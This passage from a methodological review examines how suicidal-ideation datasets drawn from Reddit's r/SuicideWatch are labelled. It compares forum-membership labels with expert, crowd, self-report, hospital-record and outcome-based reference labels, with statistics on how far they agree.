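These surveys counted disclosure to anyone, and posting on Reddit is only one way to disclose, so even the highest figure is no reason to expect most people with suicidal thoughts to appear in r/SuicideWatch. If the users of a general forum resembled the respondents in the survey with the 5% figure, about one "non-suicidal" user in twenty would have had suicidal thoughts in the past year. This estimate is rough, because the respondents averaged 60 years of age and Reddit's users are much younger. The share with such thoughts on the day they posted would also be smaller than the yearly share.

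How serious this is depends on whether the label describes the text or its author. A suicidal person's post about football is correctly labelled "non-suicidal" if the label means that the text expresses no suicidal ideation, but wrongly labelled if it means that the author has none. Nobody could detect that error by reading the post. Papers often use both meanings, describing the task as identifying people at risk in the introduction and as classifying texts in the methods section.

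Labelling by forum can also wrongly mark posts outside r/SuicideWatch as non-suicidal. Mathur and colleagues print edited extracts from a Reddit dataset on suicide risk. In one, a writer in r/depression feels overwhelmed by suicidal thoughts and asks whether to go to hospital. Another, from a forum for genderqueer people, describes seeking help after a suicide attempt and being referred to the wrong clinic. It doesn't mention current thoughts of suicide, but Hasan and Saquer's rubric would count it as suicidal because of the attempt. If a dataset builder had used these forums for comparison, both posts would have been labelled non-suicidal. The people in the dataset the extracts came from had all posted in r/SuicideWatch too, so labelling by user instead of by post would have marked both writers as suicidal.

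Second accounts also make user-level labels unreliable. A person may post in r/SuicideWatch from a throwaway and use their main account for everything else, so the main account looks like a good control. *Temporal and diurnal variation in social media posts* puts throwaway accounts at nearly 14% in r/SuicideWatch, compared with 9% in an earlier study, and suggests that people are more inclined to create temporary identities when they want to discuss suicide. The 14% comes from a search of usernames, which would have missed throwaways with ordinary-looking names.

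Shimgekar and colleagues tried to get a cleaner control group by choosing 500 people who had never taken part in any mental health forum. This excludes people who discuss their distress openly in r/depression, some of whom would have suicidal thoughts. It can't exclude people with suicidal thoughts who discuss their distress from another account or don't discuss it at all.

### How moderation moves disclosures

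People have always disclosed suicidal thoughts on Reddit outside r/SuicideWatch. According to Slate's *Please Do Not Downvote Anyone Who's Asked for Help* (2015), early users launched dedicated forums after noticing comments around the site from people who said they were suicidal and depressed. Users therefore partly designed the division between r/SuicideWatch and the rest of Reddit.

Moderators help to maintain the difference between forums. Shimgekar and colleagues write that r/depression, r/anxiety and r/offmychest systematically filter out explicit suicidal disclosures, while the guidelines of r/SuicideWatch encourage people to describe their own experiences. The more demanding datasets take their comparison posts from the first three forums, or others like them.

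Suppose, for example, that 100 people with suicidal thoughts post in r/depression, 40 of them explicitly, and that moderators remove 30 of the explicit posts. A researcher who then downloads the remaining posts will find explicit suicidal thoughts in 10 of 70, or 14%, instead of 40%. A program trained on those posts will treat an explicit statement as much stronger evidence that a post came from r/SuicideWatch than it would have without the removals. The dataset will also label all 70 posts as non-suicidal, although everyone who wrote them has suicidal thoughts. The program therefore partly learns r/depression's moderation policy. If the moderators relaxed their rules, the meaning of the labels would change even if nobody's state of mind had.

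Users who know the rules may also tone down a post for r/depression, or take the explicit version to r/SuicideWatch, before a moderator intervenes. One person could then contribute a post to each class on the same evening.

This complicates one of the better pieces of evidence for the forum label. The psychologists who reviewed those 150 users found no explicit suicidal content in the earlier posts of 87% of them, and only vague or indirect distress in those of the other 13%. A language model that estimated the probability of suicidal ideation also gave much higher scores to users' first r/SuicideWatch posts than to their last posts elsewhere. Shimgekar and colleagues conclude that implicit ideation becomes explicit at the first post in the forum. That may be right, but people who had been thinking explicitly about suicide for months would leave the same record if other forums didn't let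 them say so. On average, users first posted in r/SuicideWatch only a day and a half after their last post elsewhere. That seems a short time for their underlying thoughts to change, though it is long enough to switch forums.

The extract from r/depression in *Disordering Datasets* shows that moderation elsewhere is imperfect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing forums with strict and lax rules, or the same forum before and after a policy change.

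### Construct validity

Psychologists say a measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Here that concept, or "construct", is suicidal ideation, which can't be observed directly. Psychologists commonly divide the evidence for construct validity into four kinds.

A measure has content validity if it covers every part of a concept and nothing else. The forum label covers suicidal ideation fairly well, because it includes posts about a passing wish to be dead as well as posts about a detailed plan. Hasan and Saquer's rubric is narrower, since it defines ideation by overt intention, past attempts or concrete planning and has no obvious place for a passive wish to die. The forum label is worse at excluding other subjects, because it also includes posts about bereavement, worry about others and recovery. It also covers only people who are willing to seek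 support from strangers.

Convergent validity requires agreement with other measures of the same thing, such as a clinician's reading or a questionnaire. Agreement between a forum label and a reader's judgment would be fairly informative, because the label is based on where someone posted and the judgment on what they wrote. It would be much less informative if the reader knew which forum the post came from.

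The forum label is probably weakest on discriminant validity, which requires a measure to differ from measures of related but distinct things. A label for suicidal ideation shouldn't work equally well for depression, self-harm or general misery. *Using Large Language Models to Understand Suicidality* compared r/SuicideWatch with other mental health forums and some unrelated ones, and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to interpret the three main dimensions along which posts varied as resilience versus despair, validation versus advice, and high versus low distress. r/SuicideWatch stood out for struggle and despair, which people can experience without thinking about suicide. *Comparing Suicide Risk Insights* scored how similar the content posted by shared users was across forums. It gave r/SuicideWatch and r/StopSelfHarm 1.0, compared with 0.16 for r/SuicideWatch and r/Opiates. Some of this overlap is real,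 because distress and suicidal ideation often occur together.

Criterion validity is how well a measure agrees with an outside standard, such as a clinical interview at the time or a later hospital visit. Researchers can't easily test it here because Reddit accounts are pseudonymous. There is some evidence for the forum as a whole. Suicide attempts and deaths are most frequent on Mondays, and *Temporal and diurnal variation* found that r/SuicideWatch was also busiest on Mondays, with 15.6% of the week's posts, compared with the 14.3% expected if posts were spread evenly. Posting in r/AskReddit, a large general forum, peaked on Wednesdays. The researchers call this face validity, meaning that the result looks plausible. It can't validate individual labels, since the same peak could appear even if many of the posts came from worried friends.

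In the 2025 version of their article on the interpersonal theory of suicide, Shimgekar and colleagues write that earlier work has established the construct validity of computational measures of distress, because social media discussions can predict visits to emergency departments, inpatient services and counselling centres. This is criterion evidence for measures based on the content of posts, and it doesn't automatically extend to a label based on forum membership. But in 2019 Ernala and others found that schizophrenia models built on easily obtained substitutes for a diagnosis performed poorly on verified patients.

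### What a yes-or-no label leaves out

Chancellor, Sumner and colleagues used these ideas to design their labels from the beginning. In *Suicide Risk and Protective Factors in Online Support Forum Posts* (2021), they wanted to record the circumstances that make suicide more or less likely, as clinicians do, instead of a single judgment of risk.

They first checked whether their scheme was needed and fitted existing knowledge, using research and the categories of the CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System, which compiles information about suicides from sources such as death certificates and police reports. Two team members tried a draft on 25 posts, and the team revised it. To test whether people could apply the scheme consistently, they went through three rounds of 20 to 25 posts, meeting after each to settle disagreements. Agreement was good on all but one item. Finally, two raters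 divided 200 r/SuicideWatch posts between them.

| Risk factor | Posts | Protective factor | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social or relationship problem | 51% | Supportive people in the writer's life | 46% |
| Mental health symptoms or diagnosis other than suicidality | 49% | Desire to get or feel better | 29.5% |
| Money or job problem | 24% | Access to health care | 16.5% |
| School problem | 13% | Engagement in activities | 7.5% |
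| Physical health problem | 9% | Sense of purpose or hope | 4.5% |
| Abuse or violence in childhood | 8.5% | Lack of means to harm oneself | 4% |
| Recent or upcoming crisis | 5.5% | | |
| Substance use other than alcohol | 5.5% | | |
| Alcohol dependence | 5% | | |
| Death of a friend or relative | 3.5% | | |
| Legal problem | 2% | | |

Of the 200 posts, 164 mentioned at least one risk factor and 128 at least one protective factor. Since 189 mentioned at least one of the two, 103 must have mentioned both. All 200 get the same forum label, whether the writer has a therapist and a supportive family or mentions five separate problems and no help. That difference would matter to a moderator deciding whom to answer first.

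However, the number of these factors in a post is not a reliable measure of the writer's risk. Eleven posts contained none of them, mostly because they were very short, and would rank lowest on such a count, but one was a single sentence suggesting that the writer had decided to die.

The study also did not test whether posting in the forum shows suicidal ideation. The team removed the posts they found that sought help for someone else or concerned bereavement, about 1% of their 1,000 candidates. They then treated posting in a suicide crisis forum as a sign of suicidal thoughts, so they limited the mental health item to symptoms other than suicidality. Their scheme describes people they had already assumed to be suicidal, and they say it still needs validation with new raters and new data.

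### The case for the forum label

The team had grounds for its assumption, because choosing to post in a forum devoted to suicide is evidence of suicidal ideation. Someone who writes only that they are tired and can't go on could be talking about a job. In r/SuicideWatch, the same words are much more likely to be about suicide, and the author could expect other users to understand them that way.

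*Robin* similarly argues that some r/SuicideWatch posts its annotators judged non-suicidal could well be suicidal "given the correct context". So a reader who disagrees with the forum label isn't always right. The poster knew more than the reader, and their choice of forum reflects a little of that knowledge. For someone deciding whether to offer support, it is sensible to assume the poster may be suicidal, because a kind reply to a person who isn't does little harm.

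The argument is strongest for short, ambiguous posts about the writer. It doesn't show suicidal ideation in someone who posts about a friend, even though that person chose the forum just as deliberately. If the forum supplies information that the text lacks, a classifier that receives only the text can't recover it. Even if the label on the tired person's post is correct, the classifier may learn from it to treat ordinary complaints of exhaustion as signs of suicidal ideation.

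## What expert and clinical labels measure, and how reliable they are

A reference label is a judgment used to check a forum label, and the check is only as useful as that judgment is sound. Researchers can choose from six main kinds of reference label, which differ mostly in how directly they assess the person who wrote the post.

| What the label rests on | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
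|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers read the posts | How the text comes across to untrained readers | What a clinician would conclude from it |
| Experts read the posts | What trained people conclude from the text | Whether the author would confirm it |
| The author fills in a questionnaire | What the author is willing to report | Thoughts the author conceals |
| A clinician interviews the author | What the author reports, with follow-up questions about intent and timing | Thoughts the author conceals from the clinician |
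| Someone reads the author's health records | What clinicians wrote down or coded | Episodes that nobody recorded |
| Researchers follow what the author does later | Whether an attempt or death occurred | Whether the author had suicidal thoughts when posting |

Researchers can produce the first two kinds of label for Reddit without contacting anyone. The other four need the author's identity or cooperation, which are hard to get on a site with pseudonymous accounts. Human labels for r/SuicideWatch therefore usually come from people reading posts.

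### The Columbia scale and its Reddit versions

Many of those readers use categories from the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which clinicians designed for questioning people. *Resilience and its association with hopelessness, depression, loneliness, post-traumatic stress disorder*, a study of people in the Nairobi area, describes the scale's four parts. The first grades the severity of ideation in five steps: a wish to be dead, general thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, an intention to act, and an intention with a plan. The second covers intensity, such as how often the thoughts come, how long they last and how well the person can control them. The third records actual, interrupted and aborted attempts, preparations, and self-injury without intent to die. The fourth grades the physical harm that an attempt caused or could have caused.

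Columbia Psychiatry's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS)* emphasises this breadth, because a question about past attempts alone would miss people who prepared for an attempt and then changed their minds. In the Norwegian version that *Impulsivity and aggression in suicide ideators and suicide attempters* used, every question covers both the past month and the person's whole life, so an interviewer can record that someone had suicidal thoughts years ago but none in the past month.

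In 2019 Gaur and others adapted the scale for Reddit users by adding two categories, Supportive and Indicator. Four practising psychiatrists labelled 500 users. *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality*, a follow-up that Gaur led, gives the example of a user who described a struggle with suicidal tendencies that had since gone away. By the scale's criteria this person has suicidal ideation, but they were writing to support someone else, so the researchers wanted a separate category for such users. Indicator was for people who mention known risk factors, such as a divorce, a chronic illness or a relative's suicide, in sympathy with others and without expressing a wish to harm themselves. The extra categories partly make up for the fact that a reader can't ask questions, whereas an interviewer could have settled the first case by asking how recent the thoughts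 were.

The four psychiatrists agreed fairly well about users, with pairwise agreement of 0.79 and group agreement of 0.69. They later labelled individual posts, for which the follow-up reports agreement of 0.88, but that is the figure for the best of the six pairs of psychiatrists, and the average was 0.83. At this stage they disagreed so much over the 52 users in the Indicator category that the researchers dropped all of them. This removed the category meant to keep people who only mention risk factors from being counted as suicidal, a mistake the forum rule always makes.

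Later datasets reuse the category names with different definitions. *Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Semi-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes the BigData Cup, a competition with 500 labelled Reddit posts. Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) use the same four names in *Beyond the Flag* for a benchmark of 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch.

| Label | BigData Cup | Krishnan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
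| Indicator | No explicit expression about suicide | Suicide comes up only in passing or in connection with others, for example in a worried friend's post |
| Ideation | Explicit suicidal expression, no plan | Passive suicidal thoughts or significant distress, such as hopelessness, without concrete planning |
| Behavior | Explicit suicidal expression with a plan or self-harm | Active suicidal thoughts with further signs, such as considering a method or expressing urgency |
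| Attempt | Explicit mention of a past attempt | A past or imminent attempt, a farewell, or immediate plans to act |

A hopeless post that never mentions suicide would be labelled Indicator in the competition and Ideation in the benchmark. A farewell from someone who has a plan but has never made an attempt would be labelled Behavior in the competition and Attempt in the benchmark. Both schemes also differ from the clinical scale, on which thinking about a method or having a plan is still ideation. Anyone who wants to find all the posts with suicidal ideation in these datasets has to include much of Behavior, because selecting only the posts labelled "Ideation" leaves out many of the most serious cases.

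Annotators who apply a scheme with a clinical origin aren't always clinicians. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025), one faculty member and four undergraduates, all in computer science, applied the competition's categories to 2,499 more posts. Psychologists had validated the criteria.

### Four experts and a crowd

The University of Maryland (UMD) dataset provides the best-documented comparison of expert and crowd readers. Shing and colleagues asked both groups to rate each r/SuicideWatch user's risk at one of four levels. "None" meant the reader saw no evidence of suicide risk, and "low" meant some factors might suggest risk but the reader didn't really believe there was much. "Moderate" meant a genuine risk of an attempt, and "severe" meant a high risk of an attempt in the near future. Readers were judging future risk, so they could recognise a passing wish to be dead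 and still choose "low".

The four experts were a suicide prevention coordinator for the US Veterans Administration, a co-chair of a standards committee for the national suicide prevention lifeline, a doctoral student trained in suicide assessment, and a clinician in emergency psychiatry at a children's hospital. Each independently rated the same 245 users. They read only what each user had posted in r/SuicideWatch, in chronological order, and if someone had posted more than five times, the researchers divided the posts into batches of up to five. Most users had far fewer posts, about one and a half on average, so these user-level labels are often based on a single post.

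Two experts received short instructions, which listed the four levels and told them to rely on their training. The other two received long instructions that also set out four families of risk factors:

- thoughts, including explicit ideation and the feeling of being a burden
- feelings, such as hopelessness or agitation
- logistics, such as access to the means for an attempt
- context, such as earlier attempts, isolation or a major change in the person's life

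Both versions told readers never to lower a rating. If someone wrote that they were going to kill themselves and later that they had decided against it, the rating stayed at "severe". Users whose posts filled several batches received the highest rating given to any batch. This rule is sensible for a moderator worried about missing someone, but the label reflects the worst moment in the posts and may no longer describe the person's state of mind.

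The experts' average alpha over all six pairs was 0.812, just above the conventional threshold of 0.8. Shing and colleagues called it, to their knowledge, the first demonstration that clinicians could rate suicide risk reliably from social media posts. The pair with long instructions reached 0.837 and the pair with short instructions 0.768, which the researchers took as evidence that the detailed rubric helped. With only one pair for each version, the difference could also come from the individual experts. Both experts with short instructions agreed more with the long-instruction experts (0.804 to 0.831) than with each other.

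The crowd workers used the long instructions. They needed a good record on the recruiting platform, CrowdFlower, and had to agree with the researchers on seven clear test cases before starting. After discarding every batch with fewer than three ratings, the researchers had crowd labels for 865 users. The workers' alpha was only 0.554. The table compares the workers' consensus with the experts' for the 245 users both groups rated.

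| Experts' consensus | Crowd chose a lower level | Crowd chose the same level | Crowd chose a higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 29 | 7 |
| Low | 11 | 13 | 26 |
| Moderate | 17 | 47 | 51 |
| Severe | 10 | 34 | – |

The crowd matched the experts on half of the users (123). When it was wrong, it overestimated the risk more than twice as often as it underestimated it (84 users against 38). Shing and colleagues rightly consider overestimating the better kind of error if someone will review the flagged users. But the crowd also placed two of the 44 "severe" users at "low" or "none".

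Much of the disagreement between crowd workers and experts was about the degree of risk. In the same data, they agreed on whether there was any risk for 220 of 245 users, giving a kappa of 0.64, compared with 0.32 for exact agreement on the four levels. Crowd workers are therefore considerably more dependable for a yes-or-no label than for a graded one.

### Turning several ratings into one label

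When readers disagree, the dataset's builders have to decide which label to use. A majority vote treats all readers as equally reliable. Shing and colleagues combined the experts' ratings using the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates how each reader tends to err and adjusts for it.

The method starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It compares each reader's ratings with that guess to estimate how often the reader confuses one level with another. It then recalculates the most probable label for every user, giving more weight to more informative ratings, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. If one reader rates nearly everybody "severe", for example, a "severe" from that reader will count for little, while a rare "low" will count for a lot.

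The calculation uses only the ratings, so it can't detect a mistake that all the readers share. If they all mistake a dark joke for a suicide plan, the result will be a high-confidence label that the writer is at risk. The calculation also usually assumes that readers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they have all read the same misleading sentence.

In the 2018 paper, the crowd's labels came from CrowdFlower's own consensus system, but the University of Maryland now describes Dawid–Skene labels for both the crowd and the experts. Its dataset page also recommends using the expert ratings for final testing, because the experts agreed so well with each other. The CLPsych 2019 competition used the crowd's labels instead, so a high score meant that a program could reproduce the consensus of crowd workers.

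### Three psychiatrists in 2026

Agreement was much higher in Krishnan and colleagues' benchmark from September 2026. They collected its posts by hand over one week in May 2026, to test moderation tools and language models. Kim, a psychiatrist and co-author, wrote the definitions and then labelled all 516 posts. To see whether other clinicians could apply the definitions, two psychiatrists from the same hospital department joined Kim in rating a random sample of 20 posts. They had no practice round, and none of the three saw the others' ratings. The weighted kappas for the three pairs of raters were 0.938, 0.938 and 0.957.

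Quadratic weighting makes these numbers look more impressive than the raw ratings, because a one-level disagreement counts a ninth as much as a three-level one. Each pair disagreed on two or three of the 20 posts, always by one level, so their exact agreement was 85% to 90%, which is still good. But the collectors had deliberately kept more posts from the less common levels, so the sample had more posts from the two ends of the scale than they would have found by reading the forum in order. Posts at the extremes are probably easier to rate, and a wider spread of levels tends to raise a weighted kappa.

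Krishnan and colleagues write that their sample of 20 posts is too small to reveal systematic disagreement at the rarer levels, and that the other 496 labels come from a single rater. They note that trained professionals may differ, in particular, on where to draw the boundary between passive ideation and general distress. A dataset of suicidal ideation depends on that boundary more than on any other, and 20 posts are too few to show how consistently psychiatrists would draw it.

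### What agreement about a text leaves open

None of the experts in these projects had met the people they were rating. High agreement among them shows that trained readers reach the same conclusion from the same instructions and text, but not that the conclusion is true. For example, four clinicians who read a calm post by someone concealing a plan may all wrongly rate that person as low risk. Checking their ratings requires information about the author from another source.

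Shing and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't validate the clinicians' assessments because they had no health records, outcomes or questionnaires. They still argue that a program that reproduces expert judgment would be valuable, because psychiatric diagnosis itself relies largely on clinicians recognising patterns. The argument has some merit, since there is no blood test for suicidal ideation against which to check a clinician's judgment. But a clinician making a diagnosis can usually ask the patient questions, whereas a reader of r/SuicideWatch has only what the person chose to write.

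Krishnan and colleagues are stricter about their own labels, which they describe as one expert's application of a written rubric to a post and "not suicide risk". In *Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2020) object more generally to judging risk from text, because people manage how they appear online, their language is often ambiguous, and those who never share their suicidal feelings will look healthy to any reader.

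### Asking the authors

Some researchers have therefore asked the people who wrote the posts. For *Validating Machine Learning Algorithms for Twitter Data Against Established Measures of Suicidality* (2016), Braithwaite, Giraud-Carrier and colleagues recruited Twitter users through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After the researchers removed bots, inattentive respondents and inactive accounts, 135 people remained. Each had completed a four-item questionnaire on suicidal symptoms, and 17 scored above its clinical cutoff. The researchers collected up to 200 recent tweets per person, counted words in categories such as achievement and religion, and trained a program to predict from those counts who was above the cutoff. They tested the program on each person after training it on the other 134.

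The program found 9 of the 17 suicidal people and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 118. Its accuracy was 91.9%, but labelling everyone "not suicidal" would have reached 87.4%. Braithwaite and colleagues write that people at high risk "can be easily differentiated" from others, which is hard to accept when the program missed 8 of 17. Because the sample included only 17 suicidal people, the true share the program would find could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 74%.

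Ophir and colleagues had a larger sample and used the C-SSRS itself. They matched 83,292 Facebook posts to the answers of 1,002 users, also recruited through Mechanical Turk. Of these users, 361 reported at least passive ideation, and 132 of those 361 also reported a method, an intention or a plan. A program trained to predict the answers directly from the posts reached an AUC of 0.62 for the larger group and 0.63 for the smaller one. A second version, trained to predict personality traits, loneliness, depression and other risk factors as intermediate steps, reached between 0.70 and 0.75, though it still received only posts during testing. Its predictions didn't depend on explicit mentions of suicide.

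Work on the Chinese platform Weibo also found a limited relationship between text and questionnaire answers. Gu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Suicide Possibility Scale Detection via Sina Weibo Analytics*, predicted four parts of a suicide questionnaire, including suicidal ideation, and reported a "model validity" of at least 0.34. If that figure is a correlation, 0.34 means the text accounted for about 12% of the variation in people's answers.

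These scores are far below the 95% or more that programs have reached on forum labels, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. People who post in r/SuicideWatch have a reason to be explicit, while the Twitter and Facebook users were writing about ordinary life, and many of those with suicidal thoughts may never have mentioned them. The three studies show that the programs of the time, working from everyday posts, missed much of what users reported about themselves. They don't show how well a psychiatrist reading the same posts would have predicted the users' answers, because they tested only programs.

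The most direct way to check a forum label would be to send a questionnaire to people soon after they post in r/SuicideWatch. *Transition from Depression to Suicidal Attempt in Young Adults* used a similar method elsewhere, sending questionnaires to 12,486 social media users whose posts had been identified as suicidal. Of these, 4,318 (35%) completed the evaluation. The study examined how depression leads to attempts, so it doesn't provide an error rate for the labels. A similar response rate would also complicate a check on Reddit, because people who don't reply may differ from those who do.

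People can conceal suicidal thoughts on a form, as they can in a post, but everyone given the form is asked about them, including people who would never have raised the subject.

### Interviews and hospital records

In an interview, a clinician can ask what a person meant by a vague answer, but the result still depends on how the clinician asks. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that some health professionals phrase questions about suicide in ways that invite a denial. Shing and colleagues write that clinicians often rely partly on instinct, and that most have no specialised training for high-risk patients.

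Hospital records contain clinicians' conclusions, and researchers can sometimes link them to social media. Shing and colleagues mention a project that approached 5,256 Facebook and Twitter users in a hospital emergency department, nearly 40% of whom agreed to share both their records and their posts. Researchers often treat hospital records as the truth when judging labels from social media. *Before the Labels*, published in June 2026, questions this practice by closely examining ScAN, a dataset of suicidal thoughts and attempts recorded in the notes of one Boston hospital.

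ScAN covers 12,759 notes on 669 patients. Its builders selected hospital stays using billing codes associated with suicide and overdose. Garg and colleagues cite an estimate that such codes capture about 19% of suicide attempts and only 3% of suicidal ideation, so patients whose ideation was not coded had little chance of being included. One trained annotator labelled the passages. A supervising physician independently reviewed 330 notes (2.6%), and the physician's decision stood wherever the two disagreed.

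Garg and colleagues searched the labelled passages for words that signal negation, uncertainty or the past. Of the 897 passages labelled as showing present suicidal ideation, 27.8% contained a word that signals the past. Some of those labels may still be correct, because a note can mention a patient's psychiatric history and current thoughts in the same sentence. But a program trained on them could learn to treat an old episode as a current one. Recovery stories in r/SuicideWatch could cause the same error.

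The annotator could also mark a possible attempt as "unsure". ScAN's builders merged "unsure" with "negative" when they trained their system on the data, so notes that left the patient's intent unclear became examples of no attempt. Garg and colleagues point out that hospital labels also depend on decisions about whom to include, which period counts and what to do with doubtful cases. They don't conclude that the labels are wrong, and they didn't train a program to see whether these choices cause errors.

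Billing codes, like forum membership, let a researcher assign a label without reading anything. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) started with 5,167 adult patients whose records contained a code for self-injury. Experts then read the records and found suicide attempts in 3,250 cases. A researcher using the code alone would also have labelled the other 1,917 patients (37%) as having attempted suicide. These patients had injured themselves without suicidal intent or by accident, or the experts couldn't tell from the record.

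### Later behaviour

An attempt or a death can seem like the most objective reference label because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of a post. *A machine learning approach predicts future risk to suicidal ideation* found that scores calculated from tweets were associated with suicide death rates across US counties. This supports using the scores to measure regional differences, but it can't show that the people with high scores were the ones who died.

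Prediction for individuals has been much less successful. Ophir and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of fifty years of research in which predictions from demographic, psychological and medical factors had AUCs of only 0.56 to 0.58. The C-SSRS is also much better at identifying past attempts than future ones. According to *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties*, the original version correctly classified every past actual and interrupted attempt. When used to predict attempts, the Korean version had a sensitivity (recall) of 58.6% and a specificity of 79.6%, so it correctly ruled out about four-fifths of the people who made no attempt.

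If 50 of 1,000 people went on to attempt suicide (an invented figure), the scale would, at those rates, flag 29 of them and 194 of the others, so only 13% of the people it flagged would make an attempt. The 194 may still have reported their suicidal thoughts accurately, because most people who have such thoughts don't act on them. In the American survey figures for 2025, at least five in six adults with serious thoughts of suicide did not attempt it that year. Researchers who judged a label by attempts would count it as wrong about those adults, even if it had correctly identified their suicidal thoughts.

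## How often forum labels agree with human readers

In the two checks that came closest to asking people whether the person posting on r/SuicideWatch was suicidal, readers agreed with the forum label 80% and 86% of the time. Other datasets give figures as low as 59%, but most of their builders wanted to grade severity, not test the forum label. Anyone who uses their ratings as a test has to decide which grades count as agreement.

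The table counts a forum label as confirmed if the readers chose any category above the lowest. For the C-SSRS Reddit set, it excludes both Supportive and Indicator.

| Source | Readers | What they decided | What they rated | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* | Two psychiatrists | Whether the author clearly seems to have suicidal thoughts | 175 posts | 150 (85.7%) |
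| *Robin* | Five crowd workers per post | Whether the author is suicidal | 500 posts | 398 (79.6%) |
| *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation* | Two psychologists | Whether the post discloses suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an acute crisis | First posts of 150 users | 84% |
| Shing and colleagues | Four experts | How high the risk of suicide is | 245 users | 209 (85.3%); 159 (64.9%) at moderate or severe risk |
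| Zirikly and colleagues | Crowd workers | How high the risk of suicide is | 621 users | 462 (74.4%); 399 (64.3%) at moderate or severe risk |
| C-SSRS Reddit set | Four psychiatrists | Which of five categories fits | 500 users | 59% or 65%, depending on the version |
| Zheng and colleagues | Three annotators with a background in psychology | Which of four categories fits | 14,613 posts | 9,998 (68.4%) |
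| *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* | Mostly computer scientists | Which of four categories fits | 2,999 posts | 2,153 (71.8%) |

### Direct checks of r/SuicideWatch posts

The psychiatrists' figure comes from *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* (2018). The researchers drew 175 posts at random from r/SuicideWatch, all with at least 100 characters of text. The two psychiatrists initially agreed on 93% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.74, because both psychiatrists judged most of the posts suicidal and would have agreed on about 73% by chance. After discussing the dozen or so disputed posts, they classed 150 of the 175 (86%) as suicidal. With a sample this small, the share in the whole forum could plausibly be from 80% to 90%.

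The 25 rejected posts included requests for advice about a suicidal friend, questions about suicidal people, and posts by people who had once had suicidal thoughts but no longer wanted to die. A few had nothing to do with suicide. The researchers add that the 25 posts seemed suicidal at first from their wording alone.

However, the psychiatrists didn't judge the text alone. If a post expressed strong depression and they expected a risk of suicide, they marked it as suicidal even when its language wasn't, because they regarded posting in r/SuicideWatch as an implicit sign. That may be sensible in a clinic, but it makes the check partly circular, because they used forum membership as evidence for a label based on forum membership. The paper doesn't report how many of the 150 posts depended on this rule. If it was 15 (an invented figure), the text alone would have supported the label for 135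 of 175 posts, or 77%. The 86% is best treated as a high estimate of what readers could tell from the writing.

Robin's builders used untrained readers and a larger sample. They paid Mechanical Turk workers three cents a post to answer the question "Is the author of this social media post suicidal?" Five workers judged each post, and a majority answered yes for 398 of 500 posts from r/SuicideWatch. The workers agreed with each other fairly well (kappa = 0.78).

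Sampling error could account for most of the gap between the crowd's 80% and the psychiatrists' 86%. The psychiatrists' special rule would also raise their figure. Some crowd workers may have taken "suicidal" to mean close to an attempt, and so rejected posts that express only a passive wish to be dead. To find out, researchers would have to give the same posts to both groups, hide the name of the forum and ask about ideation in the same words.

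Hasan and Saquer seem to have found similar agreement when they checked 756 posts from their own dataset. They report a kappa of 0.897 for one author and 0.854 for the other, probably from comparing each author's reading with the forum labels. If so, the kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 95% and 93%, because the two classes in the dataset are almost equal in size and chance alone would produce about 50% agreement.

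Those percentages cover both classes, and the comparison posts include some from r/geopolitics, which are easy to recognise as non-suicidal. If the two authors agreed with every non-suicidal label, they must have confirmed about 90% and 85% of the posts from r/SuicideWatch, which is close to the psychiatrists' result. But they were checking their own dataset. Their written guidelines gave examples of non-suicidal posts, such as news of a celebrity's or a friend's suicide and everyday subjects like sport, but no rule for a despairing post that doesn't mention suicide, which is where readers are most likely to disagree.

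The psychologists' 84% also covers self-harm and acute crisis, so a stricter question about suicidal thoughts could only have lowered it.

### Suicidal posts in the comparison forums

Readers have checked far fewer posts labelled non-suicidal than posts labelled suicidal. In the 2018 study, a computer engineer on the research team read posts from three other forums with guidance from the psychiatrists. Robin's crowd workers read 500 posts from 13 forums.

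The last column below gives the share of all suicidal posts that, at these rates, would be labelled non-suicidal in a dataset with equal numbers of posts from r/SuicideWatch and the comparison source. Each figure uses the study's own confirmation rate for r/SuicideWatch.

| Comparison source | Posts read | Judged suicidal | Suicidal posts mislabelled in a balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/depression | 200 | 48 (24%) | 22% |
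| r/Anxiety | 200 | 7 (3.5%) | 4% |
| r/ShowerThoughts, for idle thoughts | 210 | 0 | 0% |
| Robin's mixture | 500 | 13 (2.6%) | 3% |

The figure for r/depression quantifies the trade-off between easy and difficult comparison forums. If the 24% rate held in SDCNL, which uses r/depression as its only comparison, more than a fifth of the posts expressing suicidal ideation would be in the comparison group, and a program that correctly recognised them would be marked wrong.

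The true share of mislabelled posts in r/depression may be higher than 24%. The psychiatrists could count strongly depressed posts as suicidal only in r/SuicideWatch, so the same text could count as suicidal in one forum and non-suicidal in the other. Moderators may also have removed some explicit posts from r/depression before the researchers downloaded the data. But the estimate is based on only 200 posts, and the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 30%.

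Readers found no suicidal posts among 210 from r/ShowerThoughts, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.4%, or one post in 70, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even so, comparison forums on unrelated topics seem to provide mostly correct negative labels for posts, though not necessarily for their authors.

### From 1,000 posts to a million

Robin contains 220,941 posts labelled suicidal and 883,770 labelled non-suicidal. Its builders checked 500 of each, so their sample gives the two classes equal weight even though the non-suicidal class is four times as large. Applying each class's error rate to all the posts in that class corrects for this.

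| Forum label | Posts in Robin | Share the crowd rejected | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal | 220,941 | 20.4% | about 45,000 |
| Non-suicidal | 883,770 | 2.6% | about 23,000 |

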